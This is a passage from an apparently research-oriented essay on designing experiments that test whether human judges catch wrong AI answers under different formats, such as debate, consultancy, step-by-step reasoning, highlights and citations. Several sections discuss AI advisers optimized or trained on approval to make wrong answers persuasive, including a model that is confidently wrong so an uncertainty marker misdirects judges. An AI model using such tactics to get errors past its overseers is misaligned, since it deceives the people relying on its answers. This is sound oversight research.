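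An experimenter can check how well an adviser argues for assigned wrong answers by finding questions the model gets wrong without any instruction, then comparing how often judges accept those wrong answers with how often they accept assigned ones of similar difficulty. If judges reject the assigned answers much more often, the adviser is probably a weak advocate. Researchers can make the adviser more persuasive by selecting its best arguments, as Khan and colleagues did, but the experiment then tests judges against a deceiver whose arguments were selected for persuasiveness, rather than an assistant that is sometimes mistaken.

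### Using more than one source

Each source supports a different claim about a format in everyday use. Natural errors can show roughly what share of a particular model's mistakes people like the judges will accept, as long as the questions resemble those that users ask. This estimate can go out of date quickly. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, further training raised false acceptance by 18 to 24 points with the same questions and pool of judges. Planted errors can show that a format itself helps people find a certain kind of mistake, because everything else about the answer stays the same, but they can't show how often users will meet that kind of mistake. Optimized errors can show that a format is unsafe to rely on if the AI has a reason, or has been under pressure, to get wrong answers accepted.

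Suppose an experimenter compares plain steps with a format that also marks the step the model was least certain about. These are invented figures for the share of wrong answers that judges accept.

| Source of the wrong answers | Plain steps | Least certain step marked |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 45% | 35% |
| Planted errors, always in the marked step | 40% | 15% |
| Optimized errors | 50% | 65% |

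With natural errors, the mark helps somewhat because the model is often uncertain where it goes wrong. With planted errors, the measured benefit is much too large because the experimenter has put every mistake where the mark directs the judge. The optimized model has learned to be certain about its false step, so the mark sends judges to a sound step and does harm. Results from planted errors alone would support the new format without reservation. The average of the three rows, 45% for plain steps and 38% for marked steps, would also favour it and would hide the harm in the optimized case.

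The experimenter should therefore report each source separately. Adding a source takes more judges, but it doesn't require training a deceptive model. A simpler substitute is to sample many answers to each question and keep the wrong one that another model rates most convincing. This is weak optimization, so it will probably understate how well a trained model could deceive judges. But if it reverses the ranking of two formats, the experimenter should not recommend the format that did better on natural errors as the best for every use.

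## How often the AI is wrong, and what a format is compared with

Experimenters have to decide how many wrong answers to include. People who check things for a living, such as airport staff looking for knives in luggage, rarely find what they are looking for. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that making a target rarer caused people searching images to miss it more often. If the same happens with AI answers, judges will accept a larger share of the wrong ones as AI improves and errors become rarer, and a format that does well in an experiment full of errors may do badly in everyday use.

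Part of this change would be reasonable. When most answers are right, a slightly doubtful one is probably right too. In signal detection terms, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should set the threshold at

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p]

where p is the share of answers that are correct. The table extends the earlier example of a judge with a d′ of 1.55 to other shares of correct answers.

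| Share of answers that are correct | Best c | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 78% | 22% |
| 75% | −0.71 | 93% | 47% |
| 90% | −1.42 | 99% | 74% |
| 99% | −2.96 | almost 100% | 99% |

The judge is equally able to tell right from wrong in every row. But judges who rarely find a mistake may also stop looking carefully, which lowers d′. If only the threshold has moved, asking judges to be stricter will reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. If their attention has lapsed, a format that makes errors easier to see might reduce both.

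What judges are told about the AI also matters. Recchia and colleagues told people that an AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". One participant, who could not settle a legal question, leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". The table is based on the same reasoning, which would have led the participant to a different verdict on the same answer if the announced error rate had been 50%.

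Recchia and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 75%, so their results can't show how vigilance changes with the error rate. A direct test would randomly assign some judges to a 10% error rate and others to 50%, and separately vary what they are told about the rate. Both groups would then judge the same final block of answers. If the 10% group accepted more of the wrong answers in that block, d′ and the time spent per answer would help show whether they had become more trusting or less attentive.

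### Half wrong or mostly right

Most of the debate experiments make the adviser wrong half the time, which gives more data on false acceptance than a lower error rate would. Suppose judges accept 40% of wrong answers in one format and 30% in another, and each format gets 400 verdicts. If half of the answers are wrong, the 10-point difference is about twice its standard error. If a tenth are wrong, the difference is smaller than its standard error, and getting the same precision would take 2,000 verdicts per format.

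*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), a post, criticizes the usual comparison conditions. In a reply, one of the researchers behind the debate experiments gave further reasons for starting from even odds that the AI is right. When a model is usually right, deferring to it already gives a high score, so even a good supervision method can improve on it only slightly. Even odds make the accuracies of different methods comparable and may help human judges stay calibrated. The researcher added that nobody would want to answer real questions with an adviser who is wrong half the time.

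The drawback of making half the test answers wrong is that it keeps judges more alert than users are. Suppose a format links to the source, and opening the link takes a minute but always exposes a wrong answer. Judges who expect half of the answers to be wrong may open most of the links, while those who expect one in twenty may open almost none. The link would look excellent in the first case and no better than a bare answer in the second. A format that prints the relevant passage beside the answer would probably lose less of its benefit when judges expect few errors, so the error rate could change which format ranks higher.

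The researcher who replied to Roger also worried that judges would defer too early once a model became fairly trustworthy. A possible remedy is to send judges mainly the answers most likely to be wrong, which would bring the error rate they see back towards half. An experiment in which half the answers are wrong would then be a fair model of the judge's work, but only if something other than the judge can pick out the suspicious answers.

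### Comparison conditions

The same error rate also determines how good the alternatives to a format look. Experimenters have used several comparison conditions, and a person who always trusts the AI performs very differently from one condition to another.

| Comparison condition | What the judge gets | Score from complete trust in an AI that is right on 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The question | None, since there is no AI answer |
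| Answer only | The question and the AI's answer | 75% |
| Assigned consultancy | An argument for a side that the experimenter picks, right half the time | 50% |
| Open consultancy | An argument for the side that the AI believes | 75% |
| Deference baseline | Nothing, because the experimenter counts every AI answer as accepted | 75% |

*Open consultancy* is the closest to ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge, and an ordinary assistant chooses its own answer, as the consultant does in open consultancy.

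*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that almost any informative format will beat an unaided judge, because a judge who works alone usually has less information than one who hears from an AI. Assigned consultancy is also a weak baseline, since beating it with debate shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. The deference baseline is harder to beat and becomes harder still as models improve.

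### When the model is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues designed two studies around an AI that is usually right. They wanted questions that laypeople would answer little better than chance, so that judges couldn't answer from their own knowledge, as some participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues probably had. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

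In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, whose direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. People first stated how probable they thought each answer was, then questioned the model freely, without the internet, and stated their probabilities again. Half of them first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer. The median time per question was about seven minutes.

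Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%, which is significantly higher (p = 0.007). Whether people benefited therefore depends on whether their accuracy with the model is compared with their accuracy without it or with the model's own accuracy.

| Comparison | Baseline | Judges with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same judges before using the model | 55% | 71% | +16 points |
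| The model alone | 75% | 71% | −4 points |
| Complete trust, if half of the model's answers had been wrong | 50% | about 60% | +10 points |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. The judges reached the right answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong. To average 71% overall, they must have been right in about 82% of the other cases. If they had been right at the same rates with a model whose direct answers were wrong half the time, they would have scored about 60%, and the format would have looked useful.

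These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.6, so the judges had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the model is right three times in four, even the best threshold would give them an accuracy of about 75%, hardly better than accepting every answer. To beat the model by a useful margin, they would have needed to get better at spotting errors, since simply rejecting more answers would have lowered their score.

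The judges also caught an error in only some of the 72 cases. In 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the judges drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. The other 12 include four in which the judge seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Questioning the model therefore exposed an error in about a fifth of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues note that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

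People who first read arguments for both answers scored 73%, against 69% for those who did not, but the difference was not significant. When the model's direct answer was wrong, those who read the arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. This result is exploratory, but it shows how a low error rate can hide a benefit. Only a quarter of the answers were wrong, so if the arguments had raised accuracy by 16 points on those and had no effect on the rest, the overall gain would have been 4 points. If half the answers had been wrong, it would have been 8 points.

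The group without the arguments had better Brier scores (0.329, against 0.376; lower is better) because they were more confident in the model and the model was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same confidence could easily have given them the worse scores.

Half of the participants also knew about a possible £6 bonus, which had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how far people moved towards the model's answer. Participants would earn the bonus if GPT-3.5, imitating their way of questioning, improved by at least 10 percentage points on 72 similar questions, but nobody earned it. Because the bonus did not directly reward right answers, this result is weak evidence about the effect of paying judges for accuracy.

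### When checking makes judges more confident

Study 2 gave judges more time and a way to check the AI's claims. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the procedure was:

1. The judge stated a probability for each answer.
2. The judge read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, which was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, and revised the probabilities. Half of the judges also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.
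3. The judge spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using other AI systems, and gave final probabilities.

One question was which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The options differed in one word, and the AI's guidance was to look up both words. Guidance should help in a case like this, because a layperson can check each word in a dictionary.

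Judges with the guidance were right 73% of the time, and judges without it 74% (p = 0.19). Ten more people, who weren't randomly assigned, did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 4 for judges who saw the AI's answer without guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and another two scored 58% and 50%. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have pulled judges' scores towards the AI's own 75%, possibly holding back the best researchers while helping the worst. The unaided group had only ten people, so this explanation still needs testing.

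The guidance was also mediocre. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. In the first wave of 67 judges, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 judges, who could earn $15 for each right answer and were told more clearly that they could research for longer. The bonus may have made both groups more thorough, but the second wave was also smaller, so a modest difference would have been harder to detect.

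Research made judges more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in the wave with the bonus. Some judges explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias. Not finding a contradiction can be evidence for an answer if a search would usually find one when the answer is wrong. Here searches usually didn't, because the subjects were hard and the guidance often pointed elsewhere, so judges gave too much weight to an unsuccessful search. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat in telling the two apart, but not enough to make them more accurate than the AI.

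To test whether a format helps people check answers, experimenters should record people's confidence before and after they use it, separately for right and wrong answers. If confidence rises by the same amount for both, the format has made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Letting the adviser choose its side

Changing the comparison condition can reverse the ranking of two formats. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) showed this with language models as judges, on nine sets of questions. In assigned consultancy, the consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. To imitate open consultancy, the team kept only the runs in which the consultant argued for the answer it gave when asked directly. Its direct answers were right on 88% of questions with a text hidden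 from the judge, 84% of questions without one, and 71% of questions with images.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, but the advantage disappeared when the advisers could choose their side. Open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts than open debate on the hidden-text questions. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

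Judges in open consultancy were about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so their good scores came from the consultant's accuracy. If a consultant is right 84% of the time, a judge who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, will score about 77%, while one who accepts every answer will score 84%. In open debate, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also slightly more of the right ones. Judges were more accurate overall in consultancy because so few answers were wrong, but debate is better for catching wrong answers, which is the purpose of oversight.

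Judges also accepted the consultant's own mistakes more often than wrong answers it had been assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions the consultant gets wrong are harder than average. A test that assigns wrong answers half the time may therefore understate false acceptance, even before judges have learned to trust the AI.

Roger argues for a more demanding version, in which developers train the advising model. The model picks a side and defends it, a non-expert estimates the probability that this side is right, and the model receives that probability as its reward. After training, people take the side the model picks as the final answer, without consulting the non-expert again.

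If a non-expert accepts 60% of the model's best arguments for right answers and 50% of its best arguments for wrong ones, following the non-expert's judgment in assigned consultancy gives the right answer 55% of the time. But a model that can predict these rates and is rewarded only for acceptance gets the most reward by always choosing the right side, so trusting its choice would give the right answer every time. If the two acceptance rates were swapped, the same training would produce a wrong answer every time, while assigned consultancy would still be right 45% of the time.

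The argument depends on whether truth is easier to defend when nobody argues back. Another researcher replied that a single adviser could give a layperson equally plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. In debate, the judge can compare the two arguments. Roger accepted that debate would probably do better with very capable AI but thought it unclear when this would begin to matter. He gave a 70% probability that trained open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY.

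Roger notes that ordinary training on human feedback is close to open consultancy. Wen and colleagues found that training small models on approval made them more convincing when they were wrong but hardly more accurate. This is evidence against the hope that rewarding convincing arguments will lead a model to the truth. Kenton and colleagues prompted their consultants but didn't train them, so their results don't test Roger's version.

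### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that complete trust can't inflate. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it argued for the right answer over 90% of the time, so believing it every time would beat most forms of supervision on accuracy. Their *agent score difference* instead measures how much more an AI gains from arguing for the truth than for a falsehood:

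ASD = log p₁ − log p₀

Here p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after an AI argues for it, and p₀ is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after an AI argues for that one. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who always believes the AI has p₁ = p₀ = 1 and scores zero, however often the AI is right.

The score doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, but in this form it does depend on how trusting the judge is. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.69, more than twice the score in the previous example, although the gap is still 20 points. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend using a version based on the Brier score in practice, because logarithms can become infinite. That version equals twice the gap between p₁ and p₀, so it gives 0.4 in both examples.

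One experiment applied the measure to 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored below an unaided judge, which means that the AI would have had less reason to tell the truth under consultancy than if it had been rewarded according to the judge's own opinion. The experiment was a small demonstration, and its results depend on how well a model lies when instructed to. Human experiments could use the same measure if they include arguments for both answers to each question.

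### Better than the person, or better than the AI

The choice of baseline has shaped the wider research on people working with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

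| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people identified fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, almost the same pattern as in Recchia and colleagues' Study 1. In an experiment with the same design but with pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

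Comparing a format with unaided people makes sense when a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons, or when the AI may not share human values. Comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the person adds accuracy, but an AI's score on honest answers is a poor guide to what it would do if it had a reason to deceive. A judge who scores slightly below the AI may still be worth having if they catch its most harmful mistakes. Readers need the scores of the unaided judge and the AI alone, as well as both error rates.

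Explanations made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, but most judges had no chance to learn how reliable the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in that analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. People who had explanations without this feedback did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.31). People who had both tended to do better (g = +0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so differences in tasks or participants may explain the result. Feedback also reveals the AI's error rate, so an experiment could tell one group the rate at the start and give another group feedback, to test whether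 feedback teaches people to use the explanations or only shows them how often the AI is wrong.

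## Matching formats for length, detail and information

Two formats that present the same answer usually differ in several ways. In the paint problem, written steps make the answer longer, give the judge intermediate figures to check, and make the AI seem careful. If judges do better with the steps than with the bare answer, any of these differences could be the cause. Even the short steps and the model's original solution, which use the same sums, differ in length, wording and detail.

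The cause of a difference between formats matters to anyone who wants to apply the result elsewhere. Suppose judges catch more errors with a diagram than with text, and the diagram comes with a list of the quantities in the problem. If the list explains the improvement, developers could add it to ordinary text and skip the diagram. Someone who is only choosing between two finished products can compare them without matching them first.

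*Matching* means making formats alike except for the difference being studied. Experimenters can rewrite one text into each format, give every format the same number of words, pad shorter ones with filler, vary form and content separately, or test whether readers can get the same facts from each.

### Six ways of writing out the reasoning

Lim and colleagues kept the model and the final answers the same and varied how GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning. Each of their 50 participants worked on one kind of problem: grade-school arithmetic, questions that combine facts from several passages, or logic puzzles. To test error detection, they showed each participant one problem in all six formats, in random order, with a planted error in some of them. The participant named the faulty step or chose "No error" or "I cannot determine".

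| Format | False rejection | Located the error, of those who named a step | Located the error, of all who saw one | Voted most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 58% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 88% | 22% |
| Several reasoning attempts, with a majority vote | 12.5% | 73.2% | 65% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 50% | 26% |
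| Subproblems solved in turn | 20.8% | 90.5% | 73% | 22% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 44% | 14% |

The paper's headline localization figures are in the third column, which excludes judges who missed the error or couldn't decide. The fourth column, calculated from the paper's counts, includes them, which widens plain reasoning's lead over subproblems from 5 points to 14. False rejection also includes judges who answered "I cannot determine" about a correct solution, so it partly measures uncertainty. All the percentages come from small counts.

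Participants most often chose plain reasoning as the easiest format for detecting errors (16 of 50), and they rated it highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on it. But they most often chose subproblems as the best format for finding where the reasoning went wrong (13, against 10 for plain reasoning).

Lim and colleagues used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. This keeps a format from looking better merely because the model made fewer mistakes in it. But only 27 of 140 problems passed, and the rule removed every problem that GPT-5 solved in some formats but not others. The remaining solutions averaged fewer than four steps. Splitting such short solutions into subproblems probably adds more reading than clarity, though it might help with a twenty-step solution.

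The prompts also changed more than the format. The plain reasoning prompt only asked the model to think step by step, while the plan prompt also told it to extract the relevant variables and calculate carefully. The template format began with 21 templates for mathematics problems, although a third of the test problems were about facts, so judges may have struggled with a badly chosen template rather than with templates in general. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that trace length, wording and detail may partly reflect the prompts. They give only the average number of steps across all six formats, so readers can't tell whether the shortest format did best.

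Judges saw the same problem in six formats, so they could use what they learned from one version to check another, for example by comparing the figures in a correct solution with those in a flawed one. This may be why 92% to 96% of judges suspected something in the flawed solutions in every format, even the direct answer. Random ordering spreads this help across the formats, but it doesn't show how well a judge would do with only one of them.

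For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, and every solution in the other four formats was correct. The false rejection rate for plain reasoning was therefore probably based more on factual questions, and the rate for subproblems more on arithmetic and logic. If people rarely reject a correct factual solution, this difference gave plain reasoning an advantage unrelated to its format.

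A simpler explanation for the plan's low localization score may be that the same assumption often appears in both a plan and its execution. A judge could reasonably point to either place, but only the step with the planted error counted as correct.

### Rewriting one text into each format

Zhou and colleagues avoided much of this by producing every format from the same solution. A language model first labelled the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables in each solution, along with the faulty step if there was one. A model then combined the labels with a fixed template to produce a web page in each format.

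Besides plain text, the formats were interactive text, which highlights steps that the reader moves through one at a time; pseudo-code, which resembles a simple computer program; and a graph, which links the quantities with lines. Each participant used only one format, so nobody could compare versions of a problem.

| Format | Right verdicts | Located the faulty step | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
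| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text for both verdicts and localization, but they did not differ significantly from each other in verdict accuracy. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, localization and time, which can hardly be right for all three, so its claim of an overall difference in time deserves little weight.

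Interactive text gained 7 points over plain text and the graph gained 12, although interactive text still presents the reasoning in sentences. The problem summary and coloured quantities that all the interactive formats share may therefore explain most of the improvement. If a solution to the paint problem wrongly used 450 square feet per gallon, a reader could catch the mistake by checking it against a summary that listed 400, whether the solution was a graph or a paragraph. An experiment could test this explanation by putting the same summary beside the plain text.

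Colour alone is an unlikely explanation, because highlighting had a different effect in a more closely matched test. In *HoT* (2025), researchers prompted language models to mark the facts that their reasoning relied on. They selected 120 solutions to arithmetic and reading problems, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each with identical wording but no highlights. They gave 63 students ten solutions each, either all highlighted or all plain, with up to two minutes per solution.

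| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per solution | 47 | 62 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Highlights made students faster and readier to accept. The rates of correct and false acceptance correspond to a d′ of about 1.1 with highlights and 1.4 without, and a c of −0.45 with highlights and −0.11 without. If the groups were about equal in size, the rise in false acceptances is roughly 2.6 times its standard error, while the rise in correct acceptances is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

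The researchers estimate that highlights would still improve accuracy over a whole dataset, because models are usually right. Based on the figures in the table, this holds only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Even then, the improvement would come entirely from people accepting more correct answers, and they would also accept more wrong ones.

### Length, reasons and filler

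Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations while keeping the questions and answers the same. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct, for 40 questions each. The explanations came in nine versions, combining three lengths with low, medium or high certainty. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest ones, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]," had about nine words and gave no reason.

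People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, where 0.5 is chance. Steyvers and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to length, but the longer versions also gave more reasons, which may have raised confidence instead.

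These low scores partly reflect the design, since the certainty a response expressed was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also analyzed only the responses whose wording matched that confidence. With these responses, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. The researchers simulated this condition from existing responses instead of running a new experiment.

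Experimenters can separate the effect of length from that of reasons by lengthening an answer without adding information. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a study of language models as judges, does this with a prompt that asks a model to add relevant but redundant sentences. *Judging the Judges* (2026), another study of language models, compares each answer with a padded version and a truncated one. Judges who care only about length and judges who care only about content should both prefer the original to the truncated version, but only the first group should prefer the padded version to the original.

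The same method would work with people checking answers. In the paint problem, one group could see "Each of them pays 100 dollars", a second could see the four steps, and a third could see the answer followed by a restatement of the problem as long as the steps. If the third group accepted as many wrong answers as the second and more than the first, length would explain the increase. The plain answer has to stay in the experiment because padding uses up reading time and may make some judges think the AI is avoiding the question.

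Citations can serve as filler too. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Comparing random citations with none measures the effect of having citations at all, while comparing relevant citations with random ones measures the effect of their content.

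Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Those people may have been more skeptical to begin with, so checking isn't necessarily the cause. The study measured trust, so it can't show whether random citations made people worse at recognizing wrong answers.

These results fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that restyled justifications helped language-model raters only when they contained new information. Neither finding rules out that a clearer layout helps people notice information already there, which was Zhou and colleagues' aim.

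Debate experimenters usually control length with a word limit, but equal word counts don't guarantee equal information. A small table of sums can fit the whole paint solution into twenty words, while twenty words of prose might cover only the areas and the division. A tight limit therefore favours compact formats, while a loose one gives wordier formats room to include the same information. Experimenters who use limits should try at least two, because a single limit, like a single deadline, can be misleading.

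### Varying form and content separately

In a *two-by-two design*, each form appears with each level of content, and a different group of judges sees each of the four combinations. The invented figures below show the share of correct verdicts when half of the answers are wrong.

| | Brief content | Detailed content |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% | 74% |
| Diagram | 68% | 76% |

An experimenter who compared only brief text with a detailed diagram would find a gain of 10 points and might credit the diagram. The full table shows that the diagram added 2 points and the detail added 8. It can also show whether the effects depend on each other. If the detailed diagram scored only 70%, diagrams would help with brief content and hurt with detailed content, perhaps because detailed diagrams become crowded.

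Some studies already vary several features of an answer independently. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* varied whether answers included explanations, whether they included sources, and whether their conclusions were right, so it can estimate the effect of explanations separately from that of sources. Park and colleagues combined planted errors with different tones and randomly assigned each person one combination, so nobody could compare confident and hedged versions of the same reasoning.

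Steyvers and colleagues separated certainty from length, but not length from reasons. Adding a padded nine-word answer would have done this.

A quotation is harder to separate from its content, because the exact words are part of what the judge learns. The closest match is to show one group a sentence from the source as a verified quotation and the other group a paraphrase of it. Any difference between the groups would come from judges knowing that the words are exact. Most studies instead compare a quotation with no quotation, which also changes how many facts the judge has.

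### Source, passages or explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three forms of support that differ greatly in how much information they give. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had told the same model to write these wrong answers so that they were plausible but incorrect.

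One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third saw an explanation by a language model that had read the article. Each group had 54 people, and each person judged 15 answers. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
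|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per right verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Right verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but people with the explanation were much worse at catching wrong answers. This showed less in overall accuracy because most of the answers were correct. If half the answers had been wrong, and people had accepted correct answers and caught wrong ones at the same rates, 82% of verdicts would have been right with either the article or the paragraphs and 69% with the explanation.

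The rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanation, so most of the difference between formats may come from how willing people were to accept an answer. This is uncertain because people with the explanation accepted 98% of correct answers, and a small change in a rate that close to 100% changes d′ a lot. At 96%, d′ would be 1.5.

The explanation differed from the paragraphs in form and also recommended a verdict. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was incorrect. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants who believed this had good reason to rely on what looked like an independent check. The experiment therefore shows only that people accept more errors when a model described as a checker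 defends them, not that explanations in general have this effect.

People with the paragraphs rejected 16% of the correct answers, compared with 9% for people with the whole article, possibly because the paragraphs didn't contain everything needed to confirm those answers. Missing information would matter most for answers that combine points from across the article. On short answers such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation (p = 0.02), but their lead over people with the paragraphs was not significant (p = 0.08).

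A more closely matched experiment would give every group the same three paragraphs. One group would see nothing else, a second would also see an explanation with a verdict, and a third would also see an explanation that only pointed out how the paragraphs bear on the answer. This design would separate the effects of the recommendation, the explanation and the source text. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence without recommending a decision.

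### Checking that readers can find the same facts

Two formats made from the same solution may still not give readers the same facts. A graph can leave out the reason for a step, and pseudo-code can confuse people who don't program. An experimenter can test this by showing each format to people outside the main experiment, with no time limit, and asking them to state the solution's claims. In the paint problem, the experimenter might ask how many gallons the pair should buy according to the solution, and which figures that number was calculated from.

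If readers of one format can't answer questions about the content, the format has lost information, and a poor result with it is weak evidence against similar formats that keep the information. If they can answer but take longer, the extra time is a real drawback of the format, and the experimenter should leave it in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues describe careful steps to keep the content the same, but they don't describe a test of this kind.

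Lim and colleagues asked readers which step leads most directly to the final answer. In every format, readers agreed only a little more than they would by chance, with an alpha between 0.11 and 0.37 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The question has no single right answer, so this doesn't prove that readers misunderstood the solutions. But it does suggest that they interpreted the same text differently. Questions with definite answers would be a better test of understanding.

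### Which differences survive matching

In the strictest comparison, where the words were identical, highlighting made judges faster and made them accept more wrong answers. The result comes from 63 students and one way of choosing highlights, so another study would need to confirm it. Interactive displays also do better than plain text when the underlying steps are the same, but no experiment has yet shown that the graph or the pseudo-code causes this advantage, rather than the summary and controls around them.

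Debate outperforms a single adviser assigned to a side when total length is equal but not when information is equal, because an opponent can quote what the first adviser left out. The best-matched evidence on the arguments themselves comes from Parrish and colleagues, who found that the arguments did not help judges who already had the quotations.

No such test has been run on the ranking of plain reasoning above plans and subproblems, or on the ranking of whole articles, retrieved passages and AI explanations. Both rankings might hold up, but so far each has been shown only for particular prompts and materials.

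None of the human studies described here compared an answer padded with filler against one with real reasons, a quotation against a paraphrase of the same sentence, or a debate against a single text that makes the same points for both sides. The last comparison would be easy to run with existing debate transcripts. One group would judge from the transcript, and another from a neutral summary with the same arguments and quotations. If the summary group judged as well, judges would need the opposing evidence but not the debate, and one model that reported both sides honestly could replace two debaters. If the transcript group judged better, the exchange itself would be helping, perhaps by showing which claims an opponent had tried and failed to refute.

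## When explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers

An explanation gives a judge reasons to believe an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In the paint problem, four lines of working make the wrong answer, "100 dollars each", look calculated. A judge who redoes the division will reject it, but one who only sees that there is working has more reason to accept it. If most judges don't check the working, explanations make them accept more answers, both right and wrong, much as longer answers raise confidence without helping judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

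The effect on overall accuracy again depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the rise in acceptance of correct answers, and b the rise in acceptance of wrong ones:

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

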